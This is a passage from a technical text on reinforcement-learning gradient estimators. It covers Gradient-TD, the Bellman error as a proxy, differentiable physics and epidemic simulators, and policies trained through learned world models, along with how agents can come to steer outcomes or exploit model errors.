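Gradient-TD does best in the table, but the table doesn't measure speed. The method roughly doubles the computation and adds a second step size, β, and the usual convergence proofs require v to learn faster than w. On Baird's counterexample it doesn't diverge, but after 1,000 updates the typical error in the values is still almost 2. The projected Bellman error is already close to zero by then, and the loss is so flat that the gradient is small.

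Researchers are still adapting these methods to neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (2025) combines gradient-based TD learning with eligibility traces, a short-term memory that lets one TD error correct several earlier predictions. *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how to choose the step size when using these traces.

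### How good a guide the Bellman error is

The main attraction of residual methods is that they lower a real loss, but this matters less if a lower loss doesn't mean more accurate values. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) found with proofs, toy examples and standard benchmarks that the size of the Bellman error is only weakly related to the accuracy of the values.

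One reason is that mistakes on the two sides of the Bellman equation can cancel. Suppose γ = 0.99 and every value is 100 too high. The prediction is then 100 too high and the target 99 too high, so the Bellman error has magnitude 1. If the values alternate between 1 too high and 1 too low from one state to the next, the magnitude is 1.99. The second set of values has errors a hundredth as large but nearly twice the Bellman error.

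The other reason is limited data. Fujimoto and colleagues show that infinitely many wrong value functions can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on a finite dataset. If the data contain an unrewarded step from A to B but not what follows B, then without discounting, any value satisfies the equation as long as A and B share it. A stop-gradient doesn't help, because the TD error is zero, and so is the semi-gradient update.

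In *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (2016), Geist, Piot and Pietquin asked whether reducing the Bellman error leads to good behaviour. They trained policies directly, either to minimize a form of the Bellman error or to maximize the average reward. Their Bellman error used the true values of the current policy, so the double-sampling problem didn't arise. They computed the gradients exactly, on randomly generated problems, including one set of 100 problems with 30 states and four actions each.

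Theory seemed to favour the Bellman error. Geist and colleagues prove that a policy's shortfall from the best possible value is at most

mismatch × Bellman error / (1 − γ)

The mismatch between the states used in training and those the best policy visits is the largest ratio of how often that policy visits a state to how often training samples it. In the experiments, maximizing reward generally worked much better than minimizing the Bellman error, which worked well only when training sampled roughly the states that the best policy would visit. A developer can't usually arrange that without already knowing the best policy. Maximizing reward was rather insensitive to the choice of states.

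Both papers give good reasons against treating the Bellman error as the goal, which is what residual methods do. They are weaker evidence for the semi-gradient, since Geist and colleagues compared minimizing the Bellman error with maximizing reward directly, not with semi-gradient learning. The case for the semi-gradient rests more on its speed, its record in applications, and examples such as A-split.

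### Frozen targets and steering

The parallel with the earlier cases is limited because the gradient through the target in A-split changes only the model's own estimates. Half of all episodes go to B whatever the model predicts, whereas the newspaper's response term led to more bank runs. Cutting the gradient through the target protects the accuracy of the later predictions, but it doesn't stop an agent from learning to steer outcomes, because the agent uses its value estimates to choose actions.

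Suppose the newspaper runs an agent that picks an article about a bank on Monday and makes a private forecast on Friday, with the Brier score as its loss. A calm article leaves the probability of a run at 0.60, and an alarming one raises it to 0.90. The agent forecasts honestly on Friday, so its expected loss is 0.24 after the calm article and 0.09 after the alarming one.

Q-learning, the method behind DQN, learns a value for each action in each state. Its target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, with a stop-gradient on the whole sum. It learns values of −0.24 and −0.09 for Friday's two situations, then uses them as frozen targets for Monday's two articles. Without discounting, the alarming article has a value 0.15 higher than the other, so the agent prints it. Every forecast was honest, and no derivative passed through the readers or the target.

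The information about the readers came from trying both articles and comparing the results, as in score-function training. To remove the pressure to print the alarming article, the developer would have to keep Friday's score from counting towards Monday's choice, for example by setting γ to 0 on that step. Both articles would then have a value of 0, so the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

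## Policies trained through physics and population simulators

A robot's developer can often calculate the effect of an action, because engineers know mechanics well enough to simulate it, whereas the newspaper's agent could learn what an alarming article does only by printing some. A differentiable simulator computes the robot's next position and the derivatives that measure how that position would change if the motors pushed slightly harder. Developers want training to steer the outcome in this case, since a robot is supposed to move things. Whether the derivatives point the right way depends on how long the simulation runs and how abruptly objects touch, slip or miss.

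### From the final result back to every action

A simulator is a function F that takes the robot's state (its positions and velocities) and an action, and returns the next state:

s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t)

To get derivatives, developers either have software differentiate the simulation code or work out the formulas by hand. During training, the policy π reads the state and chooses an action, the simulator advances one step, and the two alternate up to step T. Developers call this unrolling. A loss L then scores the final state, and backpropagation runs through the stored steps in reverse. For each step, Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, give two formulas:

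∂L/∂s_t = ∂L/∂s_{t+1} × ∂F/∂s_t

∂L/∂a_t = ∂L/∂s_{t+1} × ∂F/∂a_t

The first passes the derivative back to the previous state, and the second gives the change in the action that would have lowered the loss. The policy also looks at the state before acting, so a change in the state changes the next action too. Including that effect, the derivative of one state with respect to the one before is

J_t = ∂F/∂s_t + ∂F/∂a_t × ∂π/∂s_t

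This is a table of numbers called a Jacobian, with one entry for each pair of state variables. The effect of the action at step k on the final loss is a product of Jacobians:

dL/da_k = dL/ds_T × J_{T−1} × … × J_{k+1} × ∂F/∂a_k

Multiplying this by ∂π/∂θ and summing over all steps gives the gradient for the policy's parameters. The whole product belongs to the response term. The direct term contains only penalties on the action itself, such as one for motor effort. With a stop-gradient on the states, only the direct term would remain, and the policy would learn to keep its motors off.

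### Long products

If every step multiplies a small change by 1.1, the change is about 13,800 times as large after 100 steps, and early actions dominate the gradient. With a factor of 0.9, the change shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size, and early actions have almost no influence on the gradient.

A huge derivative can be correct and still useless, because it describes the effect of only a tiny change in the action. A larger change may not have a proportionally larger effect, since a robot that falls over ends up on the floor whichever way it was pushed. The loss averaged over random noise may therefore slope gently even when the derivative along each simulated path is enormous. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, illustrate this with a loss shaped like a shallow bowl covered in ripples. In one version, the loss is (x/10)² + 0.1 sin(100x), and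 noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 shifts x. At x = 5, the averaged loss has a slope of 0.1, but the derivative at a single sampled point ranges from about −10 to +10. The pathwise estimator, which averages these derivatives, needs about 20,000 samples to bring its standard error down to half the slope. The score-function estimator, with the average loss as its baseline, needs only about 30, because it uses the loss values, which depend on the height of the ripples and not their steepness.

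Metz and colleagues then trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, to walk. Backpropagating through all 400 steps never produced a useful policy, despite an extensive search over training settings, and limiting the size of the gradient didn't help. They tried inserting a stop-gradient at regular intervals, which shortens the product but leaves the effect of actions on later intervals out of the gradient. With short intervals, the robot typically lunged a little way forward and stayed on its feet. With long ones, it learned nothing useful, and only a narrow range of lengths in between produced walking. PPO, which uses the score function, easily beat all of these runs.

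The policy contributes to exploding gradients. When Metz and colleagues shrank a randomly initialized policy's weights to a hundredth of their size, the product of Jacobians hardly grew, even though the physics hadn't changed. Starting with small weights can therefore help, but it doesn't guarantee the gradient will stay small once the policy has learned to move.

### Contacts and thresholds

Even a single simulated step can give a misleading gradient if the outcome jumps, as it does in a simulated bank run. Suppose an action a succeeds if a plus standard normal noise exceeds 0. Every sampled pathwise derivative is zero, but the probability of success rises with a, at a rate of 0.399 at a = 0. The score-function estimator recovers this slope because successes come with higher noise values than failures do. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give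 Better Policy Gradients?* that the pathwise derivatives are also identical across samples, so a developer who checks only their spread will think the wrong answer is precise.

Simulators often replace a jump with a steep ramp, for example by treating the floor as a stiff spring. Suppose success now rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001. The derivative is then 1,000 on the ramp and zero elsewhere, and about four samples in 10,000 land on the ramp. The gradient estimate is correct on average, but 96% of batches of 100 samples miss the ramp entirely and give an estimate of zero. Nearly all the others give 10, which is 25 times too high. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias, because the estimator looks biased in any batch of realistic size.

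The pathwise gradient can also have the wrong sign. Suppose a ball is thrown at a hinged bar of length 1, and the reward is its distance from the hinge when it hits, or zero if it passes the end. Each throw deviates from its aim by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. At an aim of 0.9, 84% of throws hit, and the reward for each hit rises one-for-one with the aim, so the pathwise estimate of the slope is +0.84. The true slope is −1.58, because aiming further out makes more throws miss. The best aim is about 0.83, but pathwise training moves past it until nearly every throw misses and the gradient approaches zero. In Suh and colleagues' simulation of a similar collision, pathwise training moved past the edge and didn't recover, while score-function training settled at a safe aim.

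Their other tests show that the better estimator depends on the physics. In one, a block pushes another towards a target over 200 steps. Pathwise training did better when contact behaved like a soft spring, but score-function training did better when the spring was 100 times as stiff. In a tennis game with a 21-parameter policy, the pathwise policy missed many balls that the score-function policy returned.

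A developer can mix the two estimates:

g = α × pathwise + (1 − α) × score-function

The usual choice of α gives more weight to the estimate with the smaller variance. In the success example, the pathwise samples have zero variance, so α is 1 and the correct estimate gets no weight. Suh and colleagues therefore lower α when the two estimates differ by more than a set tolerance.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) reran these tests in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* and confirmed the bias at jumps. They also found that the tolerance needed a different value for each task, ranging from 0.005 to 100 million. On standard robot benchmarks, however, bias mattered little. When they made ground contact 10 times as stiff for the Ant and 50 times as stiff for a one-legged hopper, weighting by variance alone at every time step gave the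 best results on both. On the hopper, the score-function estimate alone beat the pathwise estimate alone. Noise was a larger problem in these walking tasks than the bias from jumps.

### Short windows with a critic

Xu and colleagues' method, Short-Horizon Actor-Critic (SHAC), keeps the product of Jacobians short. It divides a task of, say, 1,000 steps into windows of h steps, usually 32, and cuts the gradient between them. A critic, which is a learned value function like those in the previous section, predicts the reward after the window ends. The policy maximizes

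r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^(h−1) r_{h−1} + γ^h V(s_h)

where γ is the discount factor and V the critic. The policy's gradient passes through the physics inside the window and through the critic's prediction for the last state. Training therefore favours actions that leave the robot in a state from which the critic expects high rewards, even though no gradient reaches the next window. When Xu and colleagues removed the critic, the policy learned nothing reasonable, because it pursued only the rewards within each window. The stop-gradient keeps the product short, while the critic keeps up the pressure towards later outcomes.

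They compared SHAC with PPO and another reinforcement-learning method, SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), in the same simulator. They tuned all three methods and averaged five runs of each. The hardest task was to make a humanoid's lower body run using 152 simulated muscles. SHAC took about 35 minutes to reach the reward that PPO reached after more than ten hours, and needed 382 times fewer simulation steps. After an hour and a half, its reward was twice that of the best policy from PPO or SAC. On simple tasks, the differences in training time were much smaller, and PPO was faster at the start. They also tested window lengths from 4 to 128 steps on the Ant, and 16 and 32 worked best. Shorter windows made the critic less accurate, and longer ones made the objective rougher.

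These results depended on a simulator that smoothed contacts and on rewards written as differentiable functions. They are strong evidence that training over short windows with a critic works under those conditions, but they don't show that derivatives help when contact is abrupt.

*Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2025) changed one line of SHAC to put a stop-gradient on the policy's observations. This removes the second part of J_t, the effect of the state on the policy's next action, but keeps the effect of each action on later states. Performance was comparable on tasks where the policy reads the robot's state directly, so most of the useful signal in those tasks seems to come from the physics rather than from the policy's later reactions.

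### A humanoid trained with and without derivatives

Training with derivatives doesn't always outperform PPO in recent comparisons. The survey *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026) finds substantial evidence that derivative-free methods can outperform methods that use correctly computed gradients. But in *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (2026), SHAC trained a robot controller on a task where carefully tuned PPO failed.

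In *∇Mimic*, the most detailed recent test, Lu and Chen (2026) trained a simulated humanoid with 29 motorized joints to imitate 40 recorded human motions. They compared their own method with SHAC and two versions of PPO, all in the same fast simulator. The maximum score is 1, and a humanoid that falls scores nothing for the rest of the motion.

| Method | Score after 30 minutes | After 1 hour | After 3 hours | Motions ending in a fall, of 40 |
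|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∇Mimic | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0 |
| SHAC, with its automatic stop relaxed | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 2 |
| PPO, first version | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 8 |
| PPO, second version | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 3 |

The falls are from the end of training, which came after six hours for PPO. The published version of SHAC stops when the gradient becomes too large, and it stopped within four minutes in every run. Lu and Chen traced the large gradients to single samples. In one run, one sample out of 131,072 had a gradient 2.2 billion times the median, so even after averaging, its contribution was about 17,000 times the size of a typical sample's gradient. Scaling down the whole batch's gradient doesn't help, because it shrinks the useful gradients along with the bad one.

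∇Mimic instead limits each sample's gradient to three times the batch median at every step of the backward pass. Without this limit, all three runs diverged. The method also turns the gradients into small target changes for the joints and trains the policy towards those targets several times, which gets more training out of each compute-intensive simulation. Near two kinds of contact, the simulator treats part of the derivative as constant because the true value can grow without bound. Correcting the derivatives for motors at their force limit changed about 20% of the gradients but didn't improve learning.

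The gap with PPO is large, but each version had only one run, and nobody has tried the trained policies on a real robot. The task also suits derivatives, because the reward at every instant indicates how the robot can move closer to the recorded motion. Lu and Chen warn that the method may not help when rewards arrive seconds after the actions that produced them.

### Simulated epidemics

An agent-based model simulates a population person by person. Chopra, Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Agent-based Epidemiology*, built one called GradABM. Each simulated person has an age, a disease stage and a date of last exposure, and meets others in a contact network. A healthy person's probability of infection in one step is

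q = 1 − e^(−λ)

where λ adds up the transmission rates from all infectious contacts. Two contacts with a rate of 0.1 each, for example, give a probability of 18%. Infection is a random yes-or-no event, so GradABM replaces the draw with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax.

Chopra and colleagues used the gradient to calibrate the simulator. A neural network reads data such as symptom surveys and insurance claims, and outputs the simulator's parameters, including how fast the disease spreads and how many of the infected die. For COVID-19, the loss is the squared difference between simulated and recorded deaths, and its gradient is backpropagated to the network through every infection among thousands of simulated people. Because the recorded deaths are fixed labels, training fits the simulation to them and does not train the network to change what real people do.

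They tested the calibrated model on later data from ten Massachusetts counties, forecasting one to four weeks ahead over at least four months. For COVID-19 deaths, the root mean squared error was 51, compared with 122 for calibration through a simpler epidemic model and 690 for parameters chosen by experts and random search. Derivatives alone don't explain the improvement, since gradient descent directly on the simulator's parameters, without the neural network, gave an error of 205. For influenza, it did worse than both methods that used no gradient through the simulator. Much of the best version's accuracy came from the network, which used extra data and learned from all the counties together.

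Chopra and colleagues compared interventions without using the gradient. They ran the simulator with the second dose of a COVID-19 vaccine on schedule and with it delayed, for several assumed levels of protection from the first dose. Delay led to fewer deaths when the first dose gave more than 60% protection. This agreed with earlier studies, but the experiment copied the set-up of one of them, itself an agent-based simulation, so the agreement is weak evidence about what a delay would do in a real population.

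They also rebuilt JUNE, a model of England with 55 million simulated people, in differentiable form. Calibration took 12 hours of processor time instead of 100,000, and the result matched daily deaths in London's first COVID-19 wave about as well as the original did. *DEpiABS* (2026) describes later models of this kind, including JUNE-NZ, which fitted a 2019 measles outbreak in Auckland well but generalized poorly to other settings. It also criticizes such models for leaving out people's autonomy. GradABM can let its transmission parameters drift over time to account for changes such as more frequent hand washing, but the drift is fitted to the data and wouldn't respond to a new policy tried in the simulator. As with Lin and Zrnic's coin, a good fit to past outcomes doesn't show that the model can predict what a new policy would change.

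### Choosing an intervention by gradient

A developer could use the same machinery to choose a policy, by differentiating simulated deaths with respect to, for example, a weekly limit on gatherings. This would strengthen the pressure to change the outcome where the epidemic responds smoothly, for the same reason as with the 152 muscles. One backward pass gives a separate derivative for each week's limit, whereas score-function training has to estimate each week's contribution from noisy totals. Long products of derivatives can even be informative here. In an epidemic that grows by 10% a day, one extra case today leads to about 13,800 extra cases 100 days later, as long as few people are immune, so following the derivative correctly leads to acting early.

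The pathwise gradient would still be wrong near thresholds. Suppose 10% of hospital patients die when there are fewer than 100 of them, and 20% die when there are 100 or more, because beds run out. If the expected number of patients is 100, with a standard deviation of 10, the pathwise gradient is 0.15 deaths per extra patient, the average of the two rates. The true figure is 0.55, because an extra patient also raises the chance that beds run out, which adds ten deaths at once. If the developer treats the burden of preventing one admission as equivalent to 0.3 deaths, training on the pathwise gradient would relax the limit on gatherings, while training on the score-function gradient in the same simulator would tighten it.

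## Policies trained through learned world models

Engineers can write down the mechanics of a robot's legs, but nobody has comparable equations for how a shirt folds. Many good physics simulators also don't return derivatives. A developer can instead train a neural network to predict what follows each action and then differentiate the network. In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note that the term "world model" now covers many kinds of learned simulator. Control researchers often use it narrowly, for a network that predicts the next state together with one that predicts the reward. The response map that Miller and colleagues fitted for their simulated lender was in effect a one-step world model.

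The policy's gradient depends on what the world model has learned about the effects of actions. A world model can predict outcomes accurately and still be wrong about those effects.

### The distal teacher

Several researchers trained policies through learned world models around 1990. In *The Truck Backer-Upper*, Nguyen and Widrow (1989) trained one network to predict how a simulated truck and trailer would move for each turn of the steering wheel. They then trained a second network to steer by backpropagating the trailer's final distance from the loading dock through the chain of predictions to every turn of the wheel.

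Schmidhuber's technical report *Making the World Differentiable* (1990) used networks with memory for both the controller and the world model. cybertronai's *pole-balance-non-markov* describes a related task in which the controller balances a pole on a cart but sees only positions, so it must infer the speeds from earlier observations. Schmidhuber's retrospective *Deep Learning* (2020) lists planning with such world models among the work of 1990.

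Jordan and Rumelhart (1991), in *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning*, considered cases where an unknown system stands between an action and the desired outcome. For example, a teacher may know where a ball should land but not how a robot's motors should move to throw it there. They called such a teacher "distal" because the target describes a distant result rather than the controller's own output.

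The shortcut of training a network on many recorded throws to map landing places back to throwing angles fails when different actions have the same outcome. Without air resistance, throws at 30° and 60° at the same speed land in the same place. A network trained on equal numbers of both with a squared-error loss will output 45°, which overshoots by 15%.

Jordan and Rumelhart's method trains a forward model, which predicts the outcome ẑ from the action u. The robot then acts, the developer measures the real outcome z, and backpropagation carries the error through the forward model to the controller. For a controller parameter w, a target z\* and the loss J = ½(z\* − z)², the equations in Jordan and Jacobs, in *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*, reduce to

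dJ/dw ≈ −(z\* − z) × ∂ẑ/∂u × ∂u/∂w

The first factor comes from the world. The second comes from the forward model and estimates how the outcome would change with the action. The third comes from the controller. The model therefore supplies only the direction and size of the correction, and the measured error determines when to stop correcting.

Suppose a motor setting u slides a block 2u centimetres, the target is 6 centimetres, and the forward model wrongly predicts 3u. The update is proportional to the model's slope times the actual error, 3 × (6 − 2u), which is zero at the correct setting, u = 3. If the developer calculated the error from the predicted outcome instead, training would stop at u = 2, and the block would slide only 4 centimetres. The distal teacher still works when the model's slope is inaccurate, as long as the sign is right and the steps are small enough. If the slope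 were negative, every update would move the block further from the target.

### Good predictions with meaningless derivatives

Jordan and Jacobs extended the method to future outcomes. Their forward model took as input the state of a cart and its pole and the force on the cart, and predicted the inverse of the time until the pole fell or the cart ran out of track. It was trained by temporal-difference learning, using its own later predictions. Training then changed the controller to bring the model's output towards zero, which corresponds to never failing. The controller learned to balance the pole in 18 of 20 runs. The task was hard to solve by luck, since only 15 of 10,000 controllers on a grid of possible weights could do it.

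They also found a weakness. The controller calculates its action from the state, so a model given both receives the same information twice and can predict well with any weight on the action.

Suppose a cart is at a distance s from the centre of its track, an action a moves it to s + a, and the controller always chooses a = −0.5s. The next position is then always 0.5s. Models that predict s + a, 0.5s and −a all fit the recorded data perfectly, but their derivatives with respect to the action are 1, 0 and −1. Training through the second model would never change the controller, and training through the third would push it in the wrong direction.

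Jordan and Jacobs used a higher learning rate for the weights on the action, which makes the model more likely to rely on the action. Brody later studied this problem of differentiating through models with redundant inputs and proposed a simple remedy that led to much faster learning. Another solution is to add random noise to the actions while recording. The cart then sometimes moves by something other than −0.5s, so only the model that predicts s + a still fits.

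### Learning from imagined experience

Most current methods go a step further than the distal teacher and take the outcomes from the model as well. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment, or in an ordinary simulator, and store each state, action, reward and next state. No parameters change.
2. Fit the world model to the stored steps. Only the world model's parameters change, and the recorded outcomes are fixed labels.
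3. Pick a stored state and let the policy and the world model alternate. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next state and reward, and so on for, say, 32 steps. Researchers call this an imagined trajectory.
4. Add up the predicted rewards, usually with a critic's estimate of what comes after the last step. Backpropagate the total through the imagined trajectory and update the policy. The world model's parameters stay frozen.
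5. Train the critic on the imagined trajectories, then return to the first step with the new policy.

Freezing the world model's parameters in step 4 keeps the update from changing them, but the derivative still passes through the model from the reward to the actions. A stop-gradient on the predicted states would block that path.

If the policy's loss also trained the world model, the easiest way to raise the predicted reward would often be to change the prediction. Jordan and Jacobs' controller was trained to reduce the predicted risk of failure. If the same update had changed the forward model, it could have brought the predicted risk to zero by making the model predict that the pole never falls. The controller would then have learned nothing, since every action would have had zero predicted risk. The residual gradient caused a milder form of this problem in A-split, where it reduced the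 loss by changing later predictions that had been correct.

### Which methods differentiate the dynamics

A developer who trains a policy in a world model can use a score-function update instead of the pathwise estimator. The world model is a program, so the developer can sample actions inside it and compare the predicted rewards.

Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*, used an approach similar to the distal teacher. They backpropagated through a learned model, but along trajectories the agent had actually followed, because errors accumulate when a model makes predictions from its own earlier predictions. Their method SVG(∞) differentiates the model over a whole trajectory. SVG(1) differentiates it for one step and uses a value function for the rest. SVG(0) needs no model of the dynamics and differentiates a learned value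 with respect to the action.

Dreamer, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in *Dream to Control* (2020), learns from imagined trajectories. Its world model compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers and predicts how the list will change, which takes less computation than predicting images. The first version of Dreamer trained its policy by backpropagating predicted values through these imagined steps, because the derivatives make efficient use of the model.

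DreamerV2 describes the state partly with discrete categories, so backpropagation through the dynamics needs an approximation that biases the gradient. In the developers' experiments, the score-function estimator, which is unbiased but noisier, worked substantially better on Atari games, while backpropagation worked substantially better for continuous control, such as moving a simulated robot's joints.

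The 2023 DreamerV3 preprint kept this division by type of action, but the version published in *Nature* in 2025 uses the score function for both types.

| Method | Trajectories used to train the policy | Source of the policy's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| SVG(∞) and SVG(1) | Real | Derivatives of the learned dynamics |
| SVG(0) | Real | Derivative of a learned value |
| Dreamer | Imagined | Derivatives of the learned dynamics |
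| DreamerV2, Atari | Imagined | Score function |
| DreamerV2, continuous control | Imagined | Derivatives of the learned dynamics |
| DreamerV3, 2025 version | Imagined | Score function |

Even without derivatives of the dynamics, DreamerV3 trains its policy to change outcomes, because the score function estimates the response term too.

### Transformers and detours

Pathwise training through a learned model has the same problem with exploding gradients as training through a physics simulator. *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Ma, Ni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, would help. A transformer connects each output directly to all earlier inputs, so a gradient can reach an old input without passing through everything in between.

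The usual transformer world model predicts the next state from all earlier states and actions. To simulate a trajectory, the developer feeds the model's predictions back in as inputs. An early action therefore affects the last state both directly and through the predicted states in between. The longest path passes through every one of those states, just as it would in a model that predicts each state from only the previous state and action. Ma and colleagues prove that the policy's gradient can grow exponentially with the number of steps even when the transformer's derivatives are bounded.

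They remove the detours by leaving out the predicted states. Their "actions world model" receives only the first state and the list of actions:

ŝ_{t+1} = g(s_1, a_1, …, a_t)

The gradient from any predicted state to any action now passes through the network once. Ma and colleagues prove that, for a single attention layer, the policy's gradient grows at most with the cube of the number of steps. Going from 100 to 200 steps raises this limit eightfold, whereas growth of 10% per step would make the gradient 13,800 times as large. The policy still takes the predicted states as input, but they put a stop-gradient on that input. They found that this didn't affect performance, which was also the result in the earlier visual-policy experiments with SHAC.

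In one test, the agent chooses the starting angle of a double pendulum, which then swings freely for up to 100 steps. The goal is for it to end in a target position. Tiny changes in the angle lead to completely different endings, so the true gradient explodes. The gradient of the transformer that received states also exploded, while the actions-only transformer gave stable gradients and a smooth approximation of the final reward. In the version of the task that trained full policies, the actions-only transformer outperformed the other world models over ten runs.

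The comparison also covered eight control tasks from the Myriad collection. The actions-only transformer was the only model that still worked reliably beyond 100 steps, and the transformer that received states did no better than the one-step model. The actions-only version also needed less experience than SAC or a transformer that learns actions directly.

On the pendulum, the learned model gave more useful derivatives than the true dynamics because it left out detail. Averaging over noise gave the same benefit in Metz and colleagues' rippled bowl. However, the evidence covers small systems, and the theory assumes that the same actions always lead to the same outcome. In a world with chance events, a list of actions may not be enough to predict the state.

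### A humanoid trained in three hours

*SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) applied pathwise training at a much larger scale. Its controller makes a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorized joints, imitate recorded human movements. One world model learns the robot's dynamics from an ordinary physics simulator and is used for all the movements, since the robot's body is the same in each. The policy trains on imagined trajectories of 32 steps, with a critic that estimates the value of the final state, much as in SHAC.

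They compared it with SONIC, a published controller trained with PPO on 128 GPUs for a week. Both controllers attempted 129,514 movements.

| Controller | Training | Movements failed |
|---|---|---|
| SONIC, released version | 128 GPUs for 168 hours | 179 |
| SuperMimic | 1 GPU for 3 hours | 25 |
| SuperMimic | 2 GPUs for 9.8 hours | 0 |

SuperMimic used about 1/7,200 as many GPU-hours as SONIC. It ran on a different type of GPU with up to 5.5 times the peak speed, and SONIC trained on 2.3 times as much motion data, but dividing by both factors still leaves a ratio of more than 500. The failure counts are less conclusive. The test counted a run as a failure if it triggered SuperMimic's stopping rule, which includes tilt, while SONIC's own criterion does not. Both systems had also trained on the tested movements, so the counts don't measure how well either handles new ones.

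In a smaller experiment with 40 recordings, Liao and colleagues compared the two approaches under more similar conditions, giving PPO in the simulator the same movements, rewards and policy size as SuperMimic. SuperMimic reached 82% of the maximum reward within 1.2 hours on one GPU. After 18 hours, PPO had reached 60% on one GPU and 72% on eight.

Part of this advantage comes from the world model running more than ten times as fast as the simulator. To isolate the effect of derivatives, Liao and colleagues also ran PPO inside the world model, on recordings of walking and running. The pathwise version needed about 1/64 as many imagined steps to match PPO's best result. Both methods had access to a learned model of the same body, so this is strong evidence that derivatives can make training far more efficient on this kind of task. However, as with ∇Mimic, the task provides an informative reward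 at every step, which suits derivatives. Liao and colleagues ran several random seeds and describe training as very stable, but they don't report the variation between runs.

The critic mattered most for rare disturbances. Training at 32 steps led to similar rewards with and without it. When a simulated push changed the standing robot's speed by 0.5 metres per second, the version trained without a critic kept stumbling, and at 4 metres per second it fell. The version trained with a critic steadied itself within 2.4 seconds across that range. The benefit of recovering from a push can come after the imagined trajectory ends, and without a critic the gradient doesn't account for that later benefit.

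The policy also worked on a physical G1, which performed a skipping jump, a side roll and two kinds of flip. Nobody had tried ∇Mimic's policies on a robot. SuperMimic has so far trained only on flat ground, without objects to handle.

### Exploiting the model's errors

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As et al., 2022) describes a common problem in this kind of training, where the policy can score well by exploiting inaccuracies in the model without doing any better in reality. Accuracy on past data does little to prevent this, because training moves the policy towards whatever the model rates highly, including untried actions.

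Suppose a delivery cart can go up to speed 3. It earns a reward equal to its speed, but above speed 2 it tips over and earns nothing. The recorded data only include speeds up to 1, so a world model that predicts reward equals speed fits them perfectly. The predicted reward has a slope of 1 at every speed, so training raises the speed to 3, where the model predicts a reward of 3 but the real cart tips over. Score-function updates inside the same model would also raise the speed to 3.

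Pathwise training is also sensitive to errors that barely affect predictions. A prediction error of 0.01 × sin(100u) never exceeds 0.01 in size, but the error in the slope with respect to u can be as large as 1.

**Fresh data.** When the cart tips over, the accident is added to the record, the world model learns about tipping, and the next policy drives more slowly. The policy's mistakes thus produce the data that correct the model. SuperMimic collects new data throughout training in a simulator, where such accidents are harmless. A real cart would have to be picked up after each one. Fresh data correct overconfidence better than excessive caution. If the model wrongly predicted that the cart would tip above speed 1.2, the policy would stay below 1.2, and the record would never include the data needed to correct the mistake. Similarly, Hudson's principal rarely tried actions that were forecast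 to turn out badly.

**Short trajectories.** Errors have fewer steps to grow when trajectories start from recorded states and stop early. SuperMimic also trains its world model on sequences of eight of its own predictions, so the model learns to correct its errors. DMO, a method that Liao and colleagues contrast with their own, takes its trajectories from the simulator and only its derivatives from the learned model, as the distal teacher did. This limits accumulated error, but every policy update needs new simulation. Short trajectories would not have helped with the cart, because its model was wrong after one step.

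**Ensembles and uncertainty penalties.** A developer can train several world models from different starting weights. They tend to agree where there are data and may disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement, D, can serve as a penalty:

predicted reward − λ × D

Suppose D is zero for cart speeds up to 1 and (speed − 1)² above that. With λ = 1, training settles at speed 1.5, faster than anything in the record but still safe. With λ = 0.25, it settles at 3 and the cart tips over. With λ = 5, it settles barely above the recorded speeds. The developer has to choose λ without knowing the speed at which the cart tips. Liao and colleagues mention RWM-U, which trains robot policies from existing data by running PPO inside the world model with an uncertainty penalty.

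LAMBDA, a method by As and colleagues, draws several plausible world models from an estimated probability distribution and simulates the policy in each. It uses the highest estimate of the reward, which encourages the policy to try promising actions, and the highest estimate of the safety cost, which keeps the policy away from anything that one of the models predicts to be dangerous. The gradients of both estimates pass through the world models to the policy. LAMBDA was tested on six simulated tasks in which a robot had to reach goals or push a box without hitting obstacles. It stayed within the safety limits on all six and learned from less experience than the methods it was compared with.

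These defences depend on at least one model predicting the danger correctly. As and colleagues explicitly assume that the true dynamics lie within the range of their plausible models. The training data for the cart's models includes no examples of a cart tipping over. If the models all extend the same straight line to speed 3, their predictions agree, the penalty is zero and none of the safety estimates shows the danger.

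### Influence that the model leaves out or invents

A world model also determines which kinds of influence training can find. Liao and colleagues explain that earlier work on motion tracking penalized the robot for pressing its own limbs together, because policies that act with random noise had learned to press nearby limbs together to damp the noise and improve their score for matching speeds. SuperMimic's policy has no such noise in its imagined trajectories, so the trick gains nothing there, and Liao and colleagues dropped the penalty. The simulator still adds noise to the actions during data collection, where the trick might still improve the score, but the policy's update doesn't reward it.

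The same effect can occur with the newspaper's forecasts. Suppose it has always printed 0.60 and 60% of banks have had runs. A world model that predicts 0.60 whatever the newspaper prints fits this record perfectly. Its response term is zero, so training through it, like training with a stop-gradient, leaves the forecast at 0.60, although a forecast of 0.80 would raise the real probability to 0.68 and score better.

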